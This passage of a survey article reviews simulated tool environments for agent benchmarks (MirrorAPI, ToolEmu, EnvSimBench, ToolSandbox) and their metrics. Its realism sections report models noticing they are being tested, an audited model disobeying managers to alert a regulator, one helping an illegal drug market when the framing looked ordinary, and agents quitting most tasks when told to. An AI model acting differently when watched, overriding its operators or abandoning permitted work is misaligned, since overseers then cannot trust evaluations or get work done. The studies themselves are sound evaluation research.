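They also had o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, explain how an API might have produced its response, without revealing the response. For a museum directory, an explanation might be that the service matches the city's name and sorts the results by distance. Removing overlong explanations left 44,440. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the plain and explained pairs together, going through the data five times. MirrorAPI can write an explanation before its response, but by default it writes only the response.

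The explanations seem to have made little difference. GPT-4o rated on a ten-point scale how well responses followed the documentation and the request. For successful calls to APIs outside the training data, MirrorAPI averaged 6.86. A version trained without explanations averaged 6.70, and one trained without explanations or synthetic pairs averaged 6.26. With only 200 test calls, the 0.16 gap between the first two could well be due to chance.

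### Memory, generalisation and error messages

Guo and colleagues held back 600 real pairs as a test set called MirrorAPI-Bench. Of these, 300 are successful calls to APIs that also appear in the training data. The other 300 are calls to 49 APIs that do not appear there, of which 200 succeeded and 100 failed.

They compared each simulated response with the real one in two ways. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared runs of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the simulated response that also occur in the real one, then

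$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ lowers the score of a response that is shorter than the real one. Suppose the real response is "Rain in Lyon tomorrow with a high of 12 degrees" and the simulator changes 12 to 30. Nine of the ten words match, as do seven of the nine pairs, six of the eight triples and five of the seven runs of four. The BLEU score is 78, although the temperature is badly wrong. "Expect showers and 12 degrees in Lyon" has the right temperature but would score zero, because it shares no run of four words with the real response.

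The other measure compares meaning. A second model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Responses about similar things usually get a high score. The table multiplies it by 100.

| Test calls | GPT-4o, BLEU | o1-preview, BLEU | MirrorAPI, BLEU | GPT-4o, cosine | MirrorAPI, cosine |
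|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen APIs, most training data | 10.0 | 12.1 | 74.2 | 55.8 | 88.7 |
| Seen APIs, medium | 12.4 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 53.4 | 89.8 |
| Seen APIs, least training data | 14.8 | 15.9 | 86.3 | 52.8 | 94.2 |
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 | 63.1 | 69.9 |
| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 | 36.0 | 94.1 |

MirrorAPI's high scores on seen APIs probably come largely from memorization. An API that lists the languages a service supports may return the same text every time, and a model that has seen that text repeatedly in training can reproduce it. Memorization would also help explain why the score is highest for the APIs with the least training data, if those tend to have short, fixed responses. Some training pairs may also resemble test pairs too closely, since Guo and colleagues describe generating the synthetic pairs before splitting the data.

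MirrorAPI scored 35.6 on successful calls to unseen APIs, which is the best evidence that it generalises. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.5 on the same calls before training, so MirrorAPI must have learned something about how services on RapidAPI lay out their responses. But it can't have learned what is in an unseen service's database. GPT-4o also rated it below o1-preview for following the documentation, at 6.86 to 7.67. For an unfamiliar API, MirrorAPI's wording is closer to the real response, but a reasoning model without this training may write a more sensible one.

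The 89.9 on failed calls is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because many services reject a bad call in nearly the same words. MirrorAPI mainly needs to recognise the kind of mistake and reproduce a standard message. Guo and colleagues describe the split only in terms of APIs, so an unseen API may belong to the same tool as a seen one and share its error format. Realistic error messages are still useful in a benchmark, since they give an agent a chance to correct its call. But because the score covers only calls that failed, it doesn't measure how often MirrorAPI rejects a good call.

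A more informative test would compare behaviour instead of wording. *SynthTools* compared the outcomes of 161 calls sent to both programmed tools and a simulator, and 151 matched. Most of the mismatches arose because the two ran their checks in different orders, such as verifying the user's login before or after checking the parameters. BLEU could rate such a mismatch as minor or severe depending only on how similar the two error messages were.

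### The same tasks on real and simulated APIs

The most important question for a benchmark is whether agents get the same scores with simulated APIs as with real ones. Guo and colleagues tested this directly. They couldn't use StableToolBench's own tasks because many of the real APIs had disappeared, so they had GPT-4o write new requests, each based on two to five working APIs. After removing requests that looked unsolvable, they ran GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the rest with real APIs. GPT-4o then read the solution paths, and the researchers dropped every task in which an API had failed, leaving 158 tasks.

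GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA then attempted these tasks with ReAct and with DFS, on three backends: the real APIs, a simulation by GPT-4o, and MirrorAPI. Every agent scored close to its real-API result with MirrorAPI and clearly lower with GPT-4o's simulation. This held for both the solvable pass rate (SoPR) and a new score based on the final answer.

The direction is surprising, because one might expect a simulator that always supplies useful content to make tasks easier. Perhaps GPT-4o's separate responses contradicted each other or were too vague to answer the request. Guo and colleagues do not examine the failed paths to find out. They also mention no cached examples in GPT-4o's prompt. The older server supplied such examples, so the result may be unfair to it.

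This is still the best evidence for MirrorAPI because it measures what a benchmark needs, but its scope is narrow. The tasks use APIs from the collection that supplied the training data, and MirrorAPI had seen nearly all of these APIs, so the results provide little evidence about new services. Excluding tasks with failed APIs also removes the conditions under which real services and MirrorAPI should differ most. An agent that handles outages well would benefit from that skill in ordinary use of live services, but not on these tasks.

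Real APIs and MirrorAPI can also produce similar average scores while disagreeing on individual tasks. An agent could pass 79 of the 158 tasks on real APIs and the other 79 on MirrorAPI, and its two scores would match. The share of tasks with the same verdict on both backends would be more informative. With 158 tasks, sampling error is about four points for a score near 50%, and the published error bars, like those from 2024, don't include it.

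### Tuning MirrorAPI on StableToolBench

MirrorAPI did much worse on StableToolBench's own calls than on the seen APIs in its test. Its responses to 200 calls from the cache had a BLEU score of 27.1. Guo and colleagues therefore trained it further on about 110,000 other cache entries, and the resulting model, MirrorAPI-Cache, scored 84.9. The extra training hardly affected its rating on successful calls to unseen APIs, which fell from 6.86 to 6.81.

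MirrorAPI-Cache behaves somewhat like a cache that tolerates different wording. It can answer a search for "museums in Lyon" using what it learned from "Lyon museums", where the original cache would have found no match. It may also have inherited some of the cache's faults. Guo and colleagues describe the entries they trained it on as real API data, but the full cache also held simulated responses. They used about two-thirds of the cache and do not explain how they chose those entries, so it is unclear whether any simulated responses remained.

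They then ran three agents on StableToolBench with this backend and GPT-4o as the judge for SoPR.

| Agent | Method | SoPR, published average | SoPR, mean of the six groups | Final Answer Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | ReAct | 22.8 | 23.6 | 37.9 |
| ToolLLaMA | DFS | 22.9 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | ReAct | 25.9 | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | DFS | 26.4 | 28.0 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 32.0 | 32.0 | 44.3 |
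| GPT-4o | DFS | 30.9 | 32.3 | 45.3 |

Five of the six published SoPR averages don't match the group scores beside them. Recomputing the averages from those scores changes which method ranks first for GPT-4o, but the two methods are too close to tell which is better with either set of averages.

By the group means, DFS beats ReAct by less than a point here, compared with 6 to 16 points in StableToolBench's 2024 results. Guo and colleagues suggest that retrying helps less when fewer APIs fail. That is plausible, but the 2024 server also replaced many failed calls with simulated responses, so the new judge and the newer agents may explain some of the change.

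The scores can't be compared with those from 2024 because Guo and colleagues changed both the backend and the judge between the two runs. ToolLLaMA is in both sets of results, and its SoPR with ReAct fell from 48.2% to 22.8%. GPT-4o's SoPR of 32.0% with ReAct therefore isn't evidence that it uses tools less well than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had 46.6% with the same method in 2024.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade some of ToolBench's original 2023 runs, and the scores fell sharply even though the runs were the same. GPT-4 with ReAct fell from a published pass rate of 57.2% to a SoPR of 14.3%, and ToolLLaMA with DFS fell from 66.7% to 8.2%. Guo and colleagues think GPT-4o is probably a stricter judge than GPT-3.5. SoPR's rules are also stricter than ToolEval's. ToolLLaMA with DFS went from ahead of GPT-4 with ReAct to behind it, contrary to their statement that the relative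 ranking stayed the same.

### Grading only the final answer

The table's last column shows Final Answer Completeness (FAC), the share of tasks whose answer a judge labels "Solved" after reading only the request and the final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that users need the answer and care less about how the agent reached it.

Guo and colleagues trained their own judge to avoid depending on a commercial model. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo to label 3,714 answers from ToolBench's training data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the labels. When tested on 77 answers, the judge agreed with each of two people on 68 (88.3%), while the two people agreed with each other 92.2% of the time. Those rates are close, but with so few answers, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 94%. The answers also came from older agents using live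 services, so the test doesn't cover the agents and simulated responses that the judge now grades.

The software's instructions misleadingly call the score "Final-Answer-Correctness". In the prompt used to produce the training labels, Guo and colleagues tell the judge to assume the information is accurate unless it contains a severe error that conflicts with common knowledge. The answer only has to make a genuine attempt at every part of the request.

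In the Lyon example, Path A would fail because it names no museums. Path B might pass, depending on how the judge treats the missing third museum. An agent that called no tools and made up a forecast and three museums would probably pass too. FAC therefore can't distinguish an agent that uses its tools well from one that writes convincing answers without them, which is a serious weakness in a benchmark of tool use. The prompt also allows an agent to answer that nothing was available if it made "reasonable attempts", but the judge can't see whether it did.

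FAC scores in the table are 12 to 15 points higher than SoPR scores. Some of that gap could come from answers that look complete but are not supported by the tool responses. The two scores also use different judges and standards, so the gap does not measure how much agents fabricate.

The judge in *ParaAgent* also reads the tool responses. It gives separate verdicts on whether the answer is complete (89% agreement with human labels on 100 paths), whether the tool responses support the answer's claims (83%), and whether they contain enough evidence for the task (81%). Checking claims against the tool responses seems a little harder than checking completeness, but it would catch the agent that made up museums.

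### Later trained simulators

In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller simulator, with 1.5 billion parameters, to cover more than 20,000 tools. They had language models write the tools' requests and responses instead of recording real calls. These included sequences of related calls and four kinds of faulty call. A larger model judged 89.4% of the simulator's outputs acceptable, averaged over single calls, related calls and errors. This figure measures plausibility, because there were no real responses to compare the outputs with.

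In a more demanding test, Ren and colleagues trained agents on simulated tools and then tested them on real ones. An agent trained with simulated web search scored 0.417, compared with 0.424 for one trained with real search. But the researchers had given the simulator the correct answers to the questions, which a real search engine doesn't have. When the simulator imitated a retrieval tool unlike any in its training data, the agent reached only 0.341, compared with 0.417 for one trained with real retrieval, and its performance then collapsed as training continued. Such a simulator can still be useful early in training. An agent that used it for the first 30 training steps and the real tool for the remaining 70 did as well as one trained only with real retrieval.

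The simulator in *ParaAgent* is closer to MirrorAPI in method. It is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 241,949 pairs of requests and responses. A separate program checks each call and occasionally returns a network failure or a rate limit, kinds of failure that MirrorAPI's training left out. *ParaAgent* uses the simulator only to train agents and does not compare the simulator's responses with real ones.

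Other researchers still rely on prompting. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* uses a free general-purpose model to simulate the APIs and score each call. Newer models can still cause false failures. In one task from *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated professional work, the simulator, GPT-5.2, left the required database specialist out of a staff list. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the work to the only person listed and failed the task. *OccuBench* recommends rechecking that tasks are solvable whenever the simulator changes.

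Nobody outside the MirrorAPI team appears to have published a comparison of its responses with those of real APIs. *ToolOmni* (2026), an independent paper, uses MirrorAPI to evaluate an agent trained to search for tools before using them. In its evaluation, MirrorAPI answers only the calls missing from a store of real call records, and GPT-5 is the judge. ToolLLaMA's SoPR in this setup is 42.9%, almost twice what Guo and colleagues found with MirrorAPI-Cache and GPT-4o.

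The *ToolOmni* agent also has very different scores in different papers. On StableToolBench's I3 tasks, it has a SoPR of 45.1% in its own paper and a success rate of 21.3% in *ParaAgent*, even though *ParaAgent* allowed two attempts and had fewer tools to search. The judges and backends differed, so we can't tell from the two percentages how much of the gap came from MirrorAPI. Guo and colleagues have published their 158 tasks, which other researchers could use to compare MirrorAPI with real services task by task, but only while those services keep running.

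## Testing the simulators: ToolEmu and EnvSimBench

Agents can get about the same average scores with a simulator as with real APIs even when many of the simulator's individual responses are wrong, so finding those errors requires checking each call. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested ToolEmu, a safety benchmark, by having people read simulated runs and judge whether the same thing could have happened with real tools. EnvSimBench compares the simulator's results with those from running the tool's actual program.

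### ToolEmu's simulators and judge

An agent with access to a bank account, patient records or a smart lock can do serious harm, so testing it on live services is dangerous. ToolEmu instead uses a language model to simulate the tools. The benchmark has 144 test cases covering 36 toolkits (sets of related tools).

The users in these test cases mean no harm, but their requests leave out something important. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an agent to grant Alice Smith access for a delivery. If the agent doesn't check that it has the right person, it may let in a stranger.

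ToolEmu has two simulators. The standard one writes each response from the tool's description and the earlier calls in the run. The adversarial one also receives notes on what the request leaves out and which actions would be risky, and it invents data that make a failure more likely. For the delivery request, it might return a contact list with two people called Alice Smith. This helps researchers find rare failures, but the resulting failure rate can't be used to estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

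At the end of a run, a judge reads the user's request $u$ and the record of calls and responses $\tau$, and gives two scores:

$$r^s = R^s(u, \tau) \qquad\qquad r^h = R^h(u, \tau)$$

ToolEmu scores agents on safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. An agent that did nothing would be perfectly safe, so the safety score means little without the helpfulness score.

### How many of the failures were real

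In a study by Ruan and colleagues, human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be genuine failures with real tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls the remaining 31.2% ToolEmu's "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags, but here it means the share of flagged failures that were false alarms. It doesn't measure how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

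A false alarm can come from the simulator, if it produces a situation that the real tool would never allow, or from the judge, if it marks harmless behavior as a failure. False alarms do little damage when the aim is to discover new kinds of failure, because a person can read the run and discard it. Comparing agents is harder because the share of false alarms can differ between them. If ToolEmu flagged failures in 40% of each agent's runs, and reviewers upheld 60% of those failures for one agent and 80% for the other, the true failure rates would be at least 24% and 32%.

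Bonagiri and colleagues used the adversarial simulator to test whether agents would be safer if instructed to quit when they couldn't rule out harm. They tested 12 models, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Across the models, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 was safer to begin with, at 1.78, and reached 2.11 while quitting 12%.

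These gains have almost no apparent downside in ToolEmu, where every test case contains a planned risk and an agent that quits is usually right to do so. The experiment can't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a harmless task. The 2023 human review also predates Qwen3-32B, so the 68.8% figure may not apply to the failures this judge found.

### Realism changes the measured risk

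*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* sorts benchmarks by how realistic their tools are, from recorded logs through simulated tools to live services. It finds that more realistic benchmarks report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones testing similar risks. If so, a benchmark with simulated tools, like ToolEmu, would make agents look safer than they are, even though some of the failures it reports are false alarms.

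Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, however, tested Google's Gemini agents for sabotage and found that more realistic environments, with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut the measured rate to almost zero. That result comes second-hand from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), whose own experiments found both increases and decreases.

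Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic in Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another by playing both the user and the tools. Before each message or tool response reached the audited model, a copy of that model criticised it, the auditor revised it, and the copy picked the version that looked most like real use. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

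Two of the audits help explain the difference. In one, GPT-5.5 monitors emissions at a power station. In the original version, managers suppress evidence and order it to stand down, but it disobeys and alerts the regulator a second time. In the realistic version, nobody orders it to stand down, and it raises a single alert through the approved channel. In the other audit, Sonnet 4.6 is the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. It refuses when the instructions describe the market openly, but when they read like instructions for ordinary shop software, it searches the listings and ranks the sellers before stopping one turn later.

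The realistic audits were also longer, less direct and less faithful to their original instructions, so realism wasn't the only difference. Still, the results show that researchers can't correct a simulated test's risk estimate by a fixed amount, because the direction of the error depends on the model and on what the simulation leaves out.

### Whether agents notice the simulation

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish suspicion caused by a task that looks like a test from suspicion caused by an environment that looks artificial. They found that the standard version of Petri sometimes gave agents suspiciously convenient tools or responses that "seem obviously fake".

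To make the simulated environment more realistic, researchers copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then showed models pairs of coding sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell the difference, because a more realistic environment doesn't hide an unusual task.

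Ahlqvist and colleagues found a larger gap with newer models. They also gave the audited model several pairs of records, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick the more realistic record in each pair. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit record half the time.

| Model | Standard audit picked as more realistic (%) | After the realism improvements (%) |
|---|---|---|
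| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |

Many of these audits involved dramatic situations, which would make them recognisable as audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recreated 50 real coding sessions, starting each from the user's actual first message. Even then, their best single technique stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so something in the simulated environment was still recognisable.

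Picking the test out of a pair is easier than suspecting one unprompted. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned 13% of the time without extended reasoning, and 17% of the time with it, that it might be in a test. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 27% and 36%. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of suspicion probably lies between how often models mention a test and how often they pick it out of a pair.

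The effect on behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control a simulated robot, looked at hazardous episodes with visible reasoning. It found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those where the model then saw the results of its actions. The models rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, although its camera images were not photorealistic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have caused both the suspicion and the care. In one episode, the model still poured a liquid after reasoning that it was in a simulated test.

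In benchmarks like StableToolBench, an agent may be more likely to recognise a test from the requests than from the tool responses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 labelled runs as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each conventional benchmark as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, and relied mostly on cues such as exam-style questions. An agent could probably also recognise a test from ToolBench's request to name a cat after Kobe and find a hotel in Houston. But it has less reason to change its behaviour when asked to look up cat facts than when it could cover up a crime.

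Williams and colleagues also tested what a simulator needs in order to look real. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex, and had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools for the last turn. A second copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to pick out the real version. The simulated version passed as real only 11.6% of the time at first. With four additions, it passed 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The simulator could now

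- read the original session and its tool responses;
- run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- search a database of past calls and responses;
- look things up on live services without changing anything.

The simulator and the model checking it were both GPT-5.4, so a different checker might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. A response can also pass as real and still be wrong. But the improvement came from giving the same model better information, and StableToolBench's original simulator had only the documentation and up to five cached calls.

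### Predicting what a program would do

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) test whether a response is correct by comparing it with the output of a working program. They started with 191 programmed environments, such as a fund manager's records or a system for checking one-time passwords. GPT-4o mini called the tools in each environment, and software recorded the data before and after every call. Liu and colleagues then selected 400 of these calls from 167 environments.

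For each call, the simulator receives the current data $s$, the call $a$ and the tool's code $c$. It has to predict the response $\hat{o}$ and a list of changes to the data, $\hat{\Delta}$. A program then applies those changes to get the predicted new data $\hat{s}'$:

$$(\hat{o}, \hat{\Delta}) = f(s, a, c) \qquad\qquad \hat{s}' = \text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta})$$

Feedback Match is the share of calls where the predicted response exactly matches the program's response $o$. Config Match is the share where the predicted data exactly match the program's new data $s'$.

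Suppose the user in the Lyon example also wants two tickets to a museum with 40 places left on Saturday. The tool's code adds a booking, subtracts the tickets from the places left and returns a confirmation. The simulator adds the booking but leaves the number of places at 40 instead of reducing it to 38.

| | Before the call | Program | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | – | "2 tickets booked" | "2 tickets booked" |
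| Bookings | None | B1, two tickets | B1, two tickets |
| Places left | 40 | 38 | 40 |

This call passes Feedback Match and fails Config Match. Neither the agent nor a judge who reads only the solution path can see the error. If the next user asks for 39 tickets, the museum will be overbooked. If the benchmark grades the final data against a target, the agent will fail even though it made the correct call.

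### Right message, wrong data

Of the 400 calls, 100 leave the data unchanged. The other 300 make between one and twelve changes, and 200 of those calls make three to six. Liu and colleagues tested seven models, first without extended reasoning and later with it. The table covers the 300 calls that change data.

| Model | Response right (%) | Data right (%) | Data right, five or more changes (%) | Data right, with reasoning (%) |
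|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| GLM-5 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 24.7 |

On the 100 calls that change nothing, all seven models got the data right at least 99% of the time, but a simulator that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on them. Liu and colleagues found that many of the models predicted no changes on calls that should have made five or more. The calls that change nothing also raise the overall scores. Qwen3.5 had the highest overall Config Match, 42.3%, and 25 of those percentage points came from these calls.

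The most troubling errors are wrong data predictions that come with a correct response. Liu and colleagues looked at calls that should have made three or more changes and for which the model predicted the wrong data. They report that DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini still gave a correct response in 50% to 64% of these failures.

Their own tables imply that the problem is worse. There were 250 such calls, and GLM-5 got the response right on 198 of them and the data right on 42. Even if all 42 also had the right response, that leaves at least

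$$198 - 42 = 156$$

calls with the right response and the wrong data. GLM-5 failed on the data 208 times, so at least 75% of its failures came with a correct response. The same calculation gives at least 69% for GPT-5.4, 64% for DeepSeek and 61% for Gemini. The published range would fit if Liu and colleagues had divided by all 250 calls instead of by the failures.

Claude and MiniMax had far fewer of these hidden errors because their responses often failed the exact match as well. They returned a bare message such as "Security not found" where the program returned a structured record containing that message.

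### What the models got wrong

Exact matching is so strict that it can hide large differences between wrong predictions. In one call, a tool that checks a one-time password has to update five fields, including the time of the check. Six of the seven models returned the right message, but none got all five fields right. Qwen3.5 came closest, with four fields right and the time off by 34 seconds. Config Match scores this the same as GPT-5.4's prediction that nothing would change.

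No model could have known the time, because the tool reads it from the computer's clock when it runs. Liu and colleagues give figures for six models, and values like this appear in 23% to 28% of those models' failures on calls with three or more changes. Even if the failures with such values were counted as successes, the six models would still be wrong on 58% to 70% of these calls.

Some of the other errors are unambiguous. In one case, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings made more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates from the same minute, and three other models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. In another, DeepSeek reported that a task was already complete when the data in its prompt listed it as in progress. Four models gave a returned piece of equipment the same plausible status, which did not appear in the tool's code. The models seem to have relied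 on what such systems usually do. They also missed side effects. When a call should have created a new entry, such as a line in a log, 68% to 79% of the failed data predictions left that entry out.

Most models did slightly better with three changes than with two, and scores fell most sharply between one and two changes and between four and five. The scores therefore don't show the "cliff" at three changes that Liu and colleagues describe. The number of changes is also a rough measure of difficulty. For example, blocking ten consecutive days in a rental calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow the same pattern, and six models got one such call entirely right.

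Some of the groups are too small for fine comparisons. Only four calls make exactly twelve changes, so each one moves that group's score by 25 points. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to twelve. The models still generally did worse as the number of changes rose, getting the data right 53% to 81% of the time with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five. With three changes, DeepSeek got every response right but never got the data right.

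Reasoning did little for most models' scores on calls that change data. DeepSeek's score rose from 10.0% to 19.0%, but no other model gained more than 2.4 points, and GPT-5.4's score did not change. The share of Claude's messages that were correct rose much more, from 12.0% to 60.7%, probably because Claude now used the expected format. These results make it unlikely that the models originally failed just because they answered too quickly. Newer models may do better, since all of those tested were a generation or more behind the best available by late 2026.

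Training can improve a simulator's responses without improving how it updates data. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 examples, and its share of correct responses rose from 27.0% to 72.8%. Its overall data score also rose, from 29.5% to 35.0%, but only because it learned not to change data when no change was needed. On calls that do change data, its score fell from 22.3% to 13.7%. Training on a different mix of examples raised this score to 27.3%, slightly above every large model in the table. Trained simulators such as MirrorAPI could have the same problem, and their similarity scores would miss it because they measure only the response.

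The simulator in *SynthTools* matched programmed tools far more often, with perfect agreement on 14 of 20 tools. Much of the difference probably comes from what counted as a match. In EnvSimBench, a call fails if any field is wrong, and Liu and colleagues deliberately included many calls that change several fields.

### What this means for StableToolBench

StableToolBench's original simulator had a harder task than the models in EnvSimBench because it was given neither the data nor the code. The task was easier in one respect, though, since there was no database for its responses to contradict.

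The 99% score for unchanged data is not very reassuring even for tools that only read data, because the agent receives only the response. On successful calls that changed nothing, the seven models reproduced the program's response exactly only 65% to 84% of the time, even though they were given the data and the code. Some of the mismatches were only in formatting, but an error in content, such as a wrong opening time, would matter.

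EnvSimBench's findings matter most for tools that change data. StableToolBench's simulator isn't given the agent's earlier calls, so if the agent has just booked two tickets, the simulator has no record of them. A simulator that is given those calls, like ToolEmu's, can at least mention the tickets. But it has to work out the current data from the conversation before it can update them. EnvSimBench's models didn't have to do this, because the benchmark supplied the correct data before every call.

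In a real solution path, errors would also carry over from one call to the next. The best score in the larger set was Gemini's 81% on calls that make a single change. If errors were independent, three such calls in a row would all leave the right data with probability

$$0.81^3 \approx 0.53$$

StableToolBench's annotators would not have caught these errors when they compared real and simulated responses, because a booking confirmation looks the same whether or not the booking exists. A benchmark can avoid the problem by simulating only the tools that read data and writing programs for the tools that change it. This takes more work, but the two tickets would remain booked in later calls.

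## Alternatives: ToolSandbox, MCP-Persona and LiveMCP-101

ToolSandbox and MCP-Persona run their tools as programs, so a booking made in one call is still there in the next. LiveMCP-101 uses live services and works out the correct answer again each time it tests an agent. All three use language models for some of the work, but none uses a model to make up a tool's response during the test.

### ToolSandbox: events that must and must not happen

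*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that works much like a small phone. Its 34 tools handle contacts, messages, reminders, settings and so on. Most are Python functions, and those that store data share one set of databases.

In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's mobile service is off. The agent asks what to send and to whom, looks up the number and calls the sending tool, which returns a connection error. The agent turns on the mobile service and tries again, and the program adds the message to its database.

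GPT-4o plays the user. It made mistakes in about 8% of conversations, at nearly the same rate with three different agents, so its mistakes probably didn't give any of them an advantage.

To score the attempt, Lu and colleagues define four required events, or "milestones":

1. The settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. After both of these, the agent calls the sending tool with the correct arguments.
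4. After that, the message database contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

The first two can happen in either order, so an agent that checks the settings first scores as well as one that learns about the problem from the error message. Extra steps don't lower the score, though the benchmark counts them separately.

A program looks for the point in the attempt that best matches each milestone $v_i$, while keeping the milestones in a permitted order. Each match gets a similarity between 0 and 1. With $m$ milestones, the score is

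$$\text{score} = I \times \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, f(v_i))$$

where $f$ assigns each milestone to a point in the attempt. $I$ is 0 if a forbidden event, or "minefield", occurred and 1 otherwise.

An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but runs out of turns before sending the user's message still scores 0.5. GPT-4o's average of 73.0 in the original tests therefore doesn't mean that it completed 73% of the tasks.

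Minefields are mainly for impossible tasks. In one such task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. If it calls the tool that subtracts one time from another, it must have invented the current time, so that call sets its score to zero. Checking the final data wouldn't reveal this mistake, because subtracting two times doesn't change the data.

Lu and colleagues object that ToolEval's pass and win rates rely entirely on a language model, which makes them less reliable and harder to interpret. They also criticise it for giving full credit on any task the judge considers unsolvable. ToolSandbox's designers know a task is impossible because they removed a tool it needs. ToolSandbox scores each attempt separately against the milestones, so a judge doesn't have to choose between agents that take different routes. A missed milestone also shows where an agent went wrong.

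But agents earn milestone credit only for routes that the designers thought of. An agent that found the number in an old message instead of the contacts would miss the second milestone and lose a quarter of its score. Minefields also favour agents that do very little. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks and GPT-4o scored 42.0, but on tasks that needed several tool calls, Mistral scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high score on the impossible tasks to its failure to call tools.

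The designers' choices can affect rankings in less obvious ways too. GPT-4 scored 69.2 on tasks that depended on the phone's settings, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82.6. GPT-4 tended to make dependent calls at the same time, such as turning on the Wi-Fi and running a search that needs it. Such a search always fails in ToolSandbox, but it might sometimes succeed on a real phone.

### MCP-Persona: real applications rebuilt as code

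MCP-Persona and LiveMCP-101 use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets programs called servers offer tools to any compatible model. MCP-Persona covers personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (a workplace application with chats and calendars). These applications are hard to test live because they hold private data and require an account.

The team set up test accounts and recorded how the real tools behaved. Annotators wrote working calls, and a language model altered them to produce faulty ones, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments. The recordings therefore included error messages and rules missing from the documentation. A language model then used the recordings to write a Python program for each tool.

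The model finishes this work before researchers test any agent. Its code may contain mistakes, but every agent encounters the same ones, and researchers can read and correct the code.

One task begins with a user whose team has a conference deadline. The agent has to announce a project meeting in the group chat, check who has confirmed over the past three days, update the meeting's details and schedule a second meeting straight after it. It receives the chat's ID but not the calendar's or the meeting's. The planned solution has seven calls:

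1. Post the announcement.
2. List the members of the chat.
3. Read the recent messages.
4. List the calendars to find the right calendar's ID.
5. List that calendar's events to find the meeting's ID.
6. Update the meeting.
7. Create the second meeting.

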